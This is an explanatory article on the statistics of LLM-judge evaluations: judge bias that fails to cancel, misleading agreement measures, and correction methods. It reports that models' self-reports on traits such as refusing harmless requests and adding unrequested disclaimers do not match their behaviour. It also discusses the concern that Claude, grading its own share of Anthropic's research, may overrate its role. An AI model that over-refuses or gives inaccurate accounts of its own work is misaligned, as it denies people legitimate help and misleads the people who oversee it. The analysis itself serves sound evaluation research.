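*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested whether models' self-reports predict their behaviour. Earlier studies had mostly given models personality tests written for people, so a poor match between self-reports and behaviour could have meant only that human traits don't suit models. Contreras wrote 300 new items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times,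 each time in a fresh conversation, for a total of 225,000 answers. A statistical analysis of the items answered on a five-point scale grouped 100 of them into five traits.

To observe behaviour, Contreras gave each of the 25 models 20 ordinary user requests, five times each, for a total of 2,500 replies. Three LLM judges rated the replies for the same five traits, and no judge rated models from its own developer. A group of 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies. The correlations below are between the models' scores from each pair of sources.

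| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and LLM judges | People and LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts to the user, engages) | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference (stays in scope, withholds judgement) | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (refuses doubtful requests) | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (original, opinionated) | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity (preambles, disclaimers, offers) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
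| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and judges broadly agreed about how the models behaved, but the models' descriptions of themselves matched neither. The interval for the average correlation between self-reports and human ratings runs from −0.07 to 0.18. The mismatch is clearest for guardedness, because human ratings were most reliable on that trait. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

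Repeated runs of the self-reports still gave nearly identical scores, with correlations of at least 0.965, so asking each question 300 times instead of 30 would have changed almost nothing. But when Contreras asked about the same tendencies in a different format, using short scenarios with four options, the models' ranking was unrelated to the one from the original questions.

Noise in the human ratings explains part of the gap, and more raters would reduce that part. When Contreras corrected for this noise statistically, the correlation for verbosity rose from 0.40 to 0.71, which suggests that models' self-reports may track their verbosity to some extent. The other four correlations remained between −0.18 and 0.26. With only 25 models, the interval for verbosity before the correction runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Adding models would narrow it more than any number of extra answers or raters could.

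On responsiveness, the LLM judges' ratings agreed with the self-reports far more than people's ratings did. A research team without human raters would have seen a correlation of 0.53 and might have concluded that models describe this trait well. The difference remained after Contreras controlled for the replies' length and formatting. One possible cause is that training gives models a common picture of a good assistant, which shapes both how they describe themselves and what they rate highly as judges.

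The evidence for that is weak. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 has a p-value of 0.042, and testing five unrelated traits would produce at least one result that strong by chance about one time in five. The data also fit a single underlying trait that people, LLM judges and self-reports all measure with different amounts of noise. The human ratings could also be wrong, since individual raters agreed only modestly about the same reply. The result is best taken as a warning that an LLM judge may not be an independent check on what another model reports about itself.

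### Anthropic's index

In September 2026, Anthropic published a measurement in which the same family of models is both subject and grader. The company says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The measurement uses a scale by the research organization Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that an AI at AL3 can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the level called "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work had reached at least AL3, and none had reached AL5.

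凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed tier. Claude investigated how the company carried out these tasks and how much AI was involved. A separate Claude model then assigned the levels of AI involvement.

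If the 15,000 tasks were independent and each had its own rating, the 26% would have a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. If only the 378 finest categories are independent and they count equally, the standard error would be about 2.3 points. Either way, chance in the choice of tasks can't explain a rise from under 1% to 26%.

The grader's errors could matter more. Suppose the grader rates one in ten AL3 tasks as AL4 and makes no other mistakes. With 90% of the work at AL3 or above, the true share at AL4 would be about 19%, but sampling another 15,000 tasks would still give 26%.

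The February figure rules out some errors. If the same grader rated the earlier work, it can't be wrongly promoting a tenth of everything below AL4, because it would then have reported about 10% in February too. But error rates can change with the material. There may have been few tasks near the border between AL3 and AL4 in February and there were probably many by August, so a grader that is reliable on clear cases could have become too generous over that period.

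The records may be biased towards Claude. An AI agent logs every step, but a researcher's decision to abandon an approach may come up only in conversation. A Claude model that gathers evidence from these records and another that grades it could both miss the human contribution. Ansari and colleagues found that all eight of their LLM judges favoured their own answers, which suggests that separate copies of a model are a poor safeguard if Claude overrates its role. Their result does not show that Claude does so, because rating who led a task is different from rating an answer. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

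An outside review by METR, which Anthropic gave access to internal data and interviews with staff, has since supported the general picture. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reported in November that METR found the company developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. The interval is wide, roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The finding makes it more plausible that Claude's role has grown a great deal, but it can't confirm the 26%, because the pace of progress and the share of tasks that an AI leads are different quantities. To check that number, people with access to the full record would have to rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

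## When bias cancels in a comparison, and why agreement between graders does not prove it has

Most evaluation results that people act on are comparisons, including the rise in Claude's share of Anthropic's research, a company's test of whether its new model beats the old one, and a leaderboard's ranking of models. If a judge scores every answer two points too high, the error cancels when one model's average is subtracted from the other's. With a uniform bias like this, the absolute scores are wrong but the differences are unaffected, so a team that cares only about differences could go back to spending its whole budget on more questions.

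For some kinds of bias, this argument is correct.

### Errors that cancel

If a grader adds the same amount b to both models' averages, the observed difference is

(θ_A + b) − (θ_B + b) = θ_A − θ_B

and the size of b doesn't matter. A grader's general severity comes close to this pattern, provided there is room on the scale. A lenient judge that adds half a point to every answer on a scale from 1 to 5 cannot add it to answers that already deserve a 5. The better model has more of those, so it gains less from the leniency and its lead shrinks.

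A judge that only passes or fails answers never adds a constant, because its bias depends on how many answers are right. If its sensitivity q₁ and specificity q₀ are the same for both models, subtracting one expected pass rate from the other gives

p_A − p_B = (q₁ + q₀ − 1) × (θ_A − θ_B) = J × (θ_A − θ_B)

The factor J, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers equally often. The invented judge has a J of 0.9 + 0.7 − 1, or 0.6. If two models have true accuracies of 60% and 70%, it passes 66% and 72% of their answers, so a 10-point lead appears as a 6-point lead.

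The lead has the right sign but is harder to detect. The number of questions a comparison needs is proportional to the variance of the scores divided by the square of the difference. Shrinking the difference to 0.6 of its size therefore multiplies the number of questions by 1 / 0.6², or about 2.8, if the verdicts have the same variance as error-free scores. For these two models the verdicts have slightly less variance, so 2.6 times as many questions would be enough.

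A team that compares gains across several experiments also needs J to stay the same from one to the next. A true gain of 5 points would be measured as 3 points with a judge whose J is 0.6 and as 4.25 points with a judge whose J is 0.85, so a change of judge can make one improvement look larger than another of the same size. Within a single comparison, though, the equal-error judge does not bias the ranking. As the sample grows, the observed difference approaches J times the true one, which is zero only if the models are equally good, so a larger sample is the right remedy when the ranking is uncertain.

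### How one judge can have two error rates

Using the same judge, prompt and rubric for both models does not make the error rates equal. Imagine a judge that catches 90% of obvious mistakes and 50% of subtle ones, whichever model made them. Half of model A's wrong answers contain obvious mistakes, so the judge rejects 70% of its wrong answers. Three-quarters of model B's wrong answers contain obvious mistakes, so the judge rejects 80% of those. Both models are 60% correct, and the judge's sensitivity is 90% for both. The expected pass rates are

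p_A = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66

p_B = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

Model A appears to lead by 4 points, but only because its mistakes are harder to notice. This is differential bias, an error that differs between the things being compared. Length bias also produces it. A judge that adds a fixed number of points for every extra hundred words applies the same rule to every model but favours whichever writes more.

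In general, let J describe the judge's accuracy on model B's answers, and let its sensitivity and specificity be higher by δ₁ and δ₀ on model A's. Then

p_A − p_B = J × (θ_A − θ_B) + δ₁θ_A − δ₀(1 − θ_A)

The last two terms do not contain the number of questions. In the example, θ_A equals θ_B and δ₀ is −0.1, so the false gap of 0.04 remains. The table shows what a team would typically find if it gave each model its own random sample of questions and ran an ordinary test at the 5% level.

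| Questions per model | Standard error of the difference (points) | 95% interval around a 4-point gap | Chance of a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.8 | −9.3 to 17.3 | 9% |
| 500 | 3.0 | −1.9 to 9.9 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | −0.2 to 8.2 | 46% |
| 10,000 | 0.7 | 2.7 to 5.3 | nearly 100% |

If the judge had been equally accurate on both models, the last column would be 5% in every row. The test correctly detects that the judge passes A's answers more often, but the team is wrong to read this as a difference in the models' accuracy. Each added question makes this mistake more likely, because the extra data reduce the noise that had obscured the bias.

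Better experimental design also raises the chance of a false finding. Teams usually give both models the same questions, so that luck in the choice of questions affects both scores. If the two models' verdicts have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the difference between their scores, and the chance of a false finding with 500 questions rises from 26% to 46%.

Error rates differ most obviously when the judge changes between models, as it can on a leaderboard whose operators upgrade the judge but keep the old entries. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested this on four real collections of human labels, including votes from Chatbot Arena and ratings of app reviews. One LLM judge scored one group of items and a different judge scored another. The human labels for the two groups came from the same items, so there was no true difference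 between the groups. Ordinary unpaired t-tests on the judges' scores still found a difference 57% of the time on average, and paired t-tests found one 79% of the time. Arawjo chose this design as a worst case, and an evaluation that keeps one judge throughout should do better.

### When the worse model wins

In the invented example the models were equally good. If one of them is better, differential bias can hide its lead or turn it into a deficit. Schultzberg works through a product team that compares a new version of its system with the old one. The judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% on the old version's outputs, much better than the invented judge. Of the new version's outputs 65% are good, 2 points more than before, but their style is unfamiliar and the judge recognises only 87% of the good ones. The expected difference in pass rates, in points, is

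0.85 × 2 − 3 × 0.65 = −0.25

A shortfall of only 3 points in sensitivity has turned a real improvement of 2 points into a small apparent loss. If the team knew only that neither error rate differed by more than 3 points between versions, an observed change of −0.25 points would be compatible with any true change from −3.8 to +3.2 points.

Schultzberg also calculates how often the team would see the wrong sign. With a true gain of 1.6 points and 1,000 tasks for each version, the new version would look worse 58% of the time. Some of that is chance, since even a judge with equal error rates would show the wrong sign about 27% of the time. Using 10,000 tasks instead would reduce the chance of a wrong sign to 3% if the error rates were equal, but raise it to 76% if they were unequal.

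These are calculations from assumed error rates, but Fiedler found the same reversal in real data, using two small open-weight models and questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark whose answer key gives the true accuracies. Two LLM judges marked the answers. The table shows Gemma 3 12B's lead over Qwen 2.5 7B.

| Subject and judge | True lead (points) | Judged lead (points) | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen's answers |
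|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 (−7.0 to −0.7) | 0.64 | 0.67 |

None of the four intervals contains the true lead. In biology, both judges' intervals put the better model behind. Both judges were much worse at marking Gemma 3's biology answers, and with a J of 0.09 Mistral Large could hardly tell the right ones from the wrong ones. Favouritism towards a judge's own family can't explain the result, because Gemma 4 marked down its relative Gemma 3. A more capable judge would probably have done better on the biology questions.

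The last row is harder to dismiss. Gemma 4's J on the mathematics answers was moderately high and nearly the same for both models, with an interval for the difference from −0.14 to 0.08. A team that checked J would have seen no problem, but the judge's scores still showed a significant lead for a model that was not ahead. The interval is wide enough that J may still have differed between the models. Even equal values of J would not have shown that the bias cancels, because J depends only on the sum of sensitivity and specificity. A judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% on one model's answers, and 80% for both on the other's, has a J of 0.6 in each case. If both models are 60% correct, it passes 66% of the first model's answers and 56% of the second's.

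### What agreement measures

Few teams check the judge's error rate for each model. Teams usually have people score a small sample, report how well the judge agrees with them, and then run significance tests on all the judge's scores. Arawjo found this in published papers on human–computer interaction, AI and language processing, and asked some of the researchers for their data. Ethics rules prevented them from sharing it, so it isn't clear how many of their findings would hold if someone checked the error rates for each model.

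For pass/fail verdicts the most common measure is Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for lucky agreement. If a is the share of answers on which judge and human agree, and c is the share on which they would agree by chance given how often each passes answers, then

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Researchers often call a kappa from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" agreement and anything higher "almost perfect".

The judge that is 70% specific on model A's answers and 80% specific on model B's has the same κ as a judge that is 75% specific on both, when an equal number of answers from each model are pooled. Each judge agrees with the truth on 84% of the pooled answers, and chance would give 52.8%, so κ is 0.66 for both. Yet the first judge would lead a team with enough data to a false finding, and the second would not. κ misses this difference because pooling discards the information about which model's answers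 each judge got wrong.

Calculating kappa separately for each model helps only sometimes. Here it would give 0.62 for model A and 0.71 for model B, which might prompt a closer look. The judge with the same J on both models produces a false gap of 10 points, but its kappas are 0.62 and 0.59, a difference few people would worry about.

Scores on a scale raise a further problem, because agreement on a scale depends mostly on how widely the answers themselves vary in quality. The usual measure is quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. For human scores H and judge scores L, it works out as

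κ_w = 2 × Cov(H, L) / [Var(H) + Var(L) + (mean of H − mean of L)²]

If some essays deserve a 1 and others a 5, any competent judge will put them in roughly the right order, and the covariance in the numerator will be large. A bias of 0.2 points adds only its square, 0.04, to the denominator, which is small next to variances of 1 or more. But when researchers compare two averages, a bias of 0.2 points may be larger than the effect they are looking for.

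An invented example shows how a judge can agree with human graders and still favor one model. Human scores have a standard deviation of 1 point and the same average for both models. The judge's scores equal the human scores plus random noise, with an extra 0.2 points for model A's answers. Each model gives 400 answers, on separate samples of questions.

| Standard deviation of the judge's noise | Kappa without the bias | Kappa with the bias | Chance of a false finding |
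|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.33 | 0.33 | 24% |
| 1 point | 0.67 | 0.66 | 52% |
| 0.5 points | 0.89 | 0.88 | 72% |
| 0.25 points | 0.97 | 0.96 | 78% |

The bias lowers kappa by at most 0.01, which is too small a change to detect with a validation sample of ordinary size. Reducing the judge's noise raises kappa a great deal but also makes the false finding more likely, because it narrows the error bar around an incorrect difference, just as a larger sample would.

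### False positives at "almost perfect" agreement

Arawjo simulated this on a much larger scale. The simulations generated human scores for groups with no true difference between them, then judge scores with varying amounts of noise and different biases, such as a shift that favoured one group. They then applied standard tests to the judge scores. Because the groups were equally good, a test that worked correctly would have found a significant difference 5% of the time.

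On five-point scales, the false-positive rate was highest when agreement was around 0.80 to 0.90 on most of the agreement measures Arawjo tried, including quadratic-weighted kappa and the intraclass correlation. The rate fell back to 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. For judges with the same noise but no bias, the rate stayed at 5% throughout, so the bias caused the excess false positives.

The fall at the very top probably comes from rounding. When a judge must give whole marks, a bias of 0.2 points changes a mark only if noise pushes the score past the halfway point to the next one. With noise of 0.1 points, that happens to about one answer in 700, so the bias almost disappears. On seven-point scales, where half a mark is a smaller part of the overall spread, Arawjo found the peak between 0.92 and 0.95. With continuous scores, which are not rounded, the false-positive rate kept rising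 with agreement, as in the table above.

For pass/fail verdicts, by contrast, higher kappas did go with fewer false positives. A pass rate can be biased only if some verdicts are wrong, so a judge that makes few errors can't be very biased. If it is wrong on 2% of each model's answers, the false gap between the models can't exceed 4 points, and it reaches 4 only if all the errors favor the same model. But kappas that most researchers would welcome still gave weak protection. In one case with a kappa of 0.81, the false-positive rate was about 37%. If right and wrong answers are equally common, that kappa means the judge is wrong about 9.5% of the time, which allows a false gap of up to 19 points.

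Perfect agreement on a small sample does not rule out a substantial error rate. A judge that matches the human label on all 30 answers in a validation set could still be wrong on nearly 10% of answers in general.

The false-positive rate peaks at high agreement in simulations that hold the bias fixed while the noise varies. Real judges may not behave like that. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the more accurate judges were also less affected by the order of the answers, so a team that replaces a poor judge with a better one will often reduce both noise and bias. The noisy judge's lower false-positive rate is not a reason to prefer it, because its tests would miss real differences too. Still, the simulations show that a high kappa is compatible with a high risk of a false finding, so a high kappa alone is not enough to justify relying on a judge.

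### The essays that did not differ

Arawjo's example with real scores uses 860 essays by students learning English in the United States. Trained raters gave the essays nearly the same average score on each of the four topics, between 3.06 and 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the differences between topics were not significant (p = 0.47).

Six LLM judges from six providers then scored every essay, and Arawjo averaged their scores. In the accompanying fictional story, a careful researcher validates this panel against human scores for 30 randomly chosen essays on each topic and obtains a weighted kappa of 0.66. The researcher then tests the panel's scores for all 860 essays and finds a significant difference between topics (p = 0.00019). Three of the six pairs of topics still differ significantly after adjustment for multiple comparisons.

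Compared with the human raters, the panel scored essays on being busy 0.15 points too high and essays on distance learning 0.06 points too low. Even the larger error adds only about 0.02 to the average squared disagreement for its topic, so it barely affects kappa. Using judges from six companies did not remove the error. When Arawjo repeated the validation 300 times with different essays, the median kappa was 0.63, close to the original 0.66 and still "substantial". The false finding would have appeared every time, because the panel's scores for the 860 essays do not depend on which essays people check. After a correction that uses the human scores in the validation sample, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

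This is one case, and Arawjo picked the four topics because their human scores hardly differed, so it shows that a validated panel can produce a spurious result but not how often that happens. A p-value of 0.47 also does not prove that the essays were equally good, and the trained raters could have had their own biases about the topics. But the panel's p-value describes differences between the panel's scores, and the researcher in the story had no grounds for attributing those differences to the essays.

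### The improvement that disappeared

The second demonstration is fully simulated and shows the opposite. A student is building a program that gives written feedback after practice job interviews, and adds instructions that make the feedback plainer and shorter. This improves quality by 1.5 points out of 25. But the student's LLM judge rewards length. On feedback for 60 interviews, it scores the new version 0.08 points lower than the old one, with an interval for the difference from −1.15 to 0.98. The student would conclude that the instructions had no effect on quality.

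Checking the judge's agreement with human scores would not have revealed the bias. When the student scores 15 pieces of feedback from each version by hand, the intraclass correlation between those scores and the judge's is 0.83, which is in the range where false positives peaked in the other simulations. However, using the same hand scores to correct the bias gives an estimated gain of 1.43 points (0.53 to 2.32).

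With more interviews, the student would still have reached a wrong conclusion. Across 60 repetitions of the simulation, the judge's average estimate of the gain was 0.24 points. With 6,000 interviews instead of 60, the interval would have extended about 0.1 points either side of that, so the student would have found a statistically significant improvement but estimated it at about a sixth of its true size.

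The example also shows that bias can fail to cancel even when both outputs come from the same model. Only the model's instructions changed, but they changed the length of the text, which was the one feature the judge could not ignore. Schultzberg suggests that swapping one model for another might create differential bias where a small change to a prompt would not, and it is reasonable to expect a judge to treat two versions of one system more alike than two unrelated models. But whether bias cancels depends on how the outputs differ, and even a small edit to a prompt can change a feature that biases the judge.

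To find out whether bias has cancelled, a team has to look at the direction of the judge's errors for each model. It can subtract the human score from the judge's score for each answer in the validation sample, average the differences for each model, and compare the two averages. For the judge with a specificity of 70% on model A's answers and 80% on model B's, the averages would be about +6 and +2 points, and the false gap is the difference of about 4 points between them. But with 30 human-scored answers from each model, that difference has a standard error of about 10 points. A sample large enough to produce a respectable kappa can therefore be far too small to reveal a bias of this size.

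## Correcting bias with a small set of reference labels

Human scores collected to check a judge can also be used to correct for its bias. Two standard methods, the Rogan–Gladen estimator and prediction-powered inference, combine the judge's verdicts on every answer with reference labels for a small sample. The corrected results for the student essays and the interview feedback came from prediction-powered inference.

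A judge's verdicts alone can't correct the judge's bias, however many there are. The pass rate p depends on three unknowns: the model's accuracy θ and the judge's sensitivity q₁ and specificity q₀. A pass rate of 66% fits a 60% accurate model and a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. It fits equally well a 66% accurate model and a perfect judge, or a 50% accurate model and a judge with 92% sensitivity and 60% specificity. More verdicts would measure the pass rate more precisely without ruling out any of these explanations. To choose among them, the team needs information from outside the judge. It has to estimate the correction from a limited number of labels, and more verdicts don't remove the error in that estimate.

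### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

Rogan and Gladen published their method in 1978 for medical screening, where a test with known error rates flags part of a population and doctors want to know how many people are really ill. It rearranges the formula for the pass rate:

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

p = θ(q₁ + q₀ − 1) + (1 − q₀)

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

The denominator is Youden's J. For the invented judge, the last line gives (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 60%, the true accuracy.

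*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* points out that the method works only for a judge that does better than random guessing, because J is otherwise zero or negative. The method can also give impossible answers. A judge with a specificity of 70% should pass at least 30% of any set of answers, so if it by chance passes only 25% of a small set, the formula gives an accuracy of −8%, which analysts then report as zero.

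A team rarely knows q₁ and q₀, so it estimates them. Specialists mark some answers, and the team counts how many of the m₁ correct ones the judge passes and how many of the m₀ incorrect ones it rejects. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected score:

Var(θ̂) = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / J²

The three terms in the brackets come from uncertainty in the pass rate, the specificity and the sensitivity. Each is the variance of one estimated proportion, multiplied by the square of how strongly that proportion affects the result. For example, if the team's estimate of the invented judge's sensitivity is one point too high, the corrected score is θ/J points too low, which is one point in this case. Dividing by J² makes every error larger when the judge is poor.

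With labels for 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, and 1,000 verdicts, the 95% interval for the invented judge is ±9.7 points. Unlimited verdicts would eliminate the first term but narrow the interval only to ±8.4 points.

The plain formula is unreliable when labels are few, so Lee and colleagues add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts for each error rate before calculating the interval. They simulated a judge with the same error rates as the invented one, using 1,000 verdicts and 200 labels, and repeated the simulation 10,000 times at each of 21 true accuracies. Their intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time. Intervals from the raw score almost never did, except at a few accuracies where the judge's two kinds of error cancelled out.

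They also tested the method on Chatbot Arena votes, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and human preferences as the truth. The raw win rates of all six models were biased, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. The intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

A team can sometimes narrow the interval by choosing which labels to collect. If the model is 30% accurate, most of the uncertainty comes from the judge's specificity. A formula from Lee and colleagues assigns about 130 of the 200 labels to incorrect answers in this case, which narrows the interval from ±10.9 points to ±9.8. Nobody knows which answers are incorrect until a specialist has marked them, so this works best when the team has a collection that is already labeled.

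### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the error rates and estimates the bias directly. The team draws m answers at random and has specialists mark them. Let p̂ be the judge's pass rate on all the answers, p̂_L its pass rate on the labelled sample and h the specialists' pass rate on the same sample. The corrected score is

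θ̂ = p̂ + (h − p̂_L)

The part in brackets is the average of the human score minus the judge's score. In a typical sample of 200 answers, the specialists pass 120 and the invented judge passes 132, so the difference is −6 percentage points and the corrected score is 66 − 6 = 60%.

The same formula can be written as an adjustment to the human result, with a weight λ that controls how much the judge counts:

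θ̂ = h + λ(p̂ − p̂_L)

Setting λ to 1 gives the formula above, and setting it to 0 removes the judge's influence. Because the sample is random, p̂ and p̂_L are equal on average, so the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ. Comparing the judge's pass rates on the labelled sample and on all the answers indicates whether the sample was unusually easy or hard. Suppose specialists pass 63% of the sample, and the judge passes 69% of it but only 66% of all the answers. The sample was probably a little easier than the rest, so the estimate should be somewhat below 63%.

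How far below depends on the weight. With unlimited verdicts, the variance is

Var(θ̂) = [ Var(Z) − 2λ × Cov(Z, Ẑ) + λ² × Var(Ẑ) ] / m

where Z is the specialists' verdict on an answer and Ẑ is the judge's. This is smallest at

λ = Cov(Z, Ẑ) / Var(Ẑ)

For the invented judge, that is 0.144 / 0.2244, or 0.64. This equals the difference between the share of passed answers that are correct (82%) and the share of rejected answers that are correct (18%). In the example, the tuned estimate is 63 + 0.64 × (66 − 69), or 61.1%.

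At the best weight, the variance is Var(Z)(1 − ρ²) / m, where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of verdicts. If the judge marks N answers in all, including the labelled ones, the labels are worth

m_eff = m / [1 − ρ²(1 − m/N)]

labels without a judge. Arawjo recommends this formula for planning a study. The invented judge has a ρ² of 0.385 when the model is 60% accurate, so 200 labels are worth 289 if the judge marks 1,000 answers and 325 if it marks an unlimited number.

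### What 200 labels achieve

The table compares the methods for the invented judge, with 200 reference labels and unlimited verdicts.

| Method | Weight on the judge | 95% interval (points) | Human labels that would do as well alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, 100 labels of each kind | 1.67 | ±8.4 | 131 |
| Human labels alone | 0 | ±6.8 | 200 |
| Prediction-powered inference, untuned | 1 | ±5.8 | 272 |
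| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 0.64 | ±5.3 | 325 |

The team would have gotten a better estimate by ignoring the judge and reporting the specialists' pass rate than by using Rogan–Gladen. Rogan–Gladen uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores the share of correct answers in the random sample. Fiedler proves that the Rogan–Gladen estimate equals the prediction-powered formula with a weight of 1/J. For this judge the weight is 1.67, so chance differences between the sample and the rest of the answers move the estimate more than twice as much as they should.

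The Rogan–Gladen correction can do worse than no correction. The raw score is 6 points too high, but with fewer than about 100 labels, the typical error of the corrected estimate is more than 6 points. Fiedler notes that epidemiologists have known about this risk since at least 2003.

Lee and colleagues derive a condition which implies that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity can beat the human labels through the Rogan–Gladen correction only if both are above about 85%. At 90%, it does so for models with accuracies between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

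Tuned prediction-powered inference avoids this risk when there are many labels, because the weight it gives to the judge's scores falls towards zero as the judge gets worse. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches and derives conditions under which prediction-powered inference has a strictly smaller variance. Prediction-powered inference should be the default when the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers under test.

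### When the labels come from somewhere else

Rogan–Gladen is still useful when the proportion of correct answers differs between the labelled set and the new test. Suppose the 200 labels come from an earlier test on which the model was only 40% accurate. The judge passed 54% of those answers, 14 points too many. On the new test the model is 60% accurate. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the judge passes 66%.

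Untuned prediction-powered inference subtracts the 14-point bias measured on the old data and gives 52%. The tuned version gives 47% because it relies partly on the old labels, which put accuracy at 40%. Rogan–Gladen gives the right answer, 60%, because it uses only the error rates from the old data. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, accuracy was 50% on the new test and ranged from 25% to 75% on the labelled data. Of the five estimators compared, only Rogan–Gladen was unbiased across that whole range.

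If a judge has the same error rates on every model, a team can save money by labeling one model's answers, estimating those rates once, and using them to correct the scores of every later model without new labels. But a judge's error rates often differ between models, which makes this correction unsafe.

The arithmetic shows how badly this can go wrong. If two models share one set of error rates, subtracting one corrected score from the other gives

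θ̂_A − θ̂_B = (p̂_A − p̂_B) / J

The correction can therefore enlarge the raw difference but never change its sign. In the earlier example of two equally accurate models, the judge passed 66% of model A's answers and 62% of model B's. With the judge's error rates on model B's answers, J is 0.7, and the correction increases model A's false lead from 4 points to 5.7.

Fiedler found much larger errors in the comparison of Gemma 3 with Qwen 2.5. The labelled sample was a random third of the questions, marked with the benchmark's answer key. The table shows estimates of Gemma 3's lead, in points, when Mistral Large was the judge.

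| Method | Biology (true lead +4.8) | Mathematics (true lead +0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan–Gladen, each model's own error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, each model's own labels | +14.2 (9.0 to 19.5) | −0.7 (−5.0 to 3.4) |

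In both subjects, correcting with borrowed error rates gave a worse estimate than not correcting at all. With separate error rates for each model, the biology interval is more than 100 points wide, because the correction formula divides by J, which was only 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers.

Prediction-powered inference worked well in mathematics. In biology it gave the right leader, but its interval lies entirely above the true lead. With Gemma 4 as the judge, the biology estimate was almost the same, at +13.3. Because both judges led to nearly the same error, it probably came from the labelled questions, on which Gemma 3 may have done unusually well by chance. When the judge adds little information, the corrected result depends heavily on which questions happen to be labelled.

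For a single model, Fiedler gives the bias from borrowed error rates when model A's score is corrected with rates from model B:

bias = [θ_A × Δq₁ − (1 − θ_A) × Δq₀] / J_B

Here Δq₁ and Δq₀ are the judge's sensitivity and specificity on A's answers minus those on B's. In mathematics, this accounts for 5.4 of the 7.3 points by which the corrected score understated Gemma 3's accuracy. The judge's sensitivity and specificity were each about 6 points lower on Gemma 3's answers than on Qwen's. Differences of that size are hard to detect, and the interval for the difference in J included zero.

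Fiedler recommends that teams estimate the judge's error rates separately for each model before deciding to share them across models, and report those rates with intervals. This check needs labels for every model, so it saves much less labeling work, at least at first. If the judge's error rates stay similar across several models, a team has some grounds for reusing them on a similar one.

### How many labels a judge can save

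If every model needs its own reference labels, a judge may still reduce the number required. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that it can't reduce that number by more than half if its verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers are.

The proof first shows that, for pass-or-fail scores, no unbiased method that uses only the scores and not the content of the questions beats tuned prediction-powered inference. A judge can therefore multiply the value of the labels by at most 1 / (1 − ρ²). The proof then shows that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the model is correct.

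An example explains the second step. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge grades 90 of those 100 answers correctly. If the judge passes four of the ten wrong answers, it rejects the other six, and its six remaining errors must be rejections of correct answers. The number of wrong answers rejected equals the number of correct answers rejected however many wrong answers the judge passes, so a rejected answer is as likely to be correct as incorrect. If the judge made more errors than the model, a rejected answer would be more likely to be correct than incorrect.

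In the best case, this judge rejects all ten wrong answers and ten correct ones, and passes the other 80 correct answers. Then ρ² is 0.44, and each label used with the judge is worth 1.8 labels used without one. In general, if a judge is only as accurate as the model, the best possible multiplier is twice the model's accuracy, so it approaches two as that accuracy approaches 100%.

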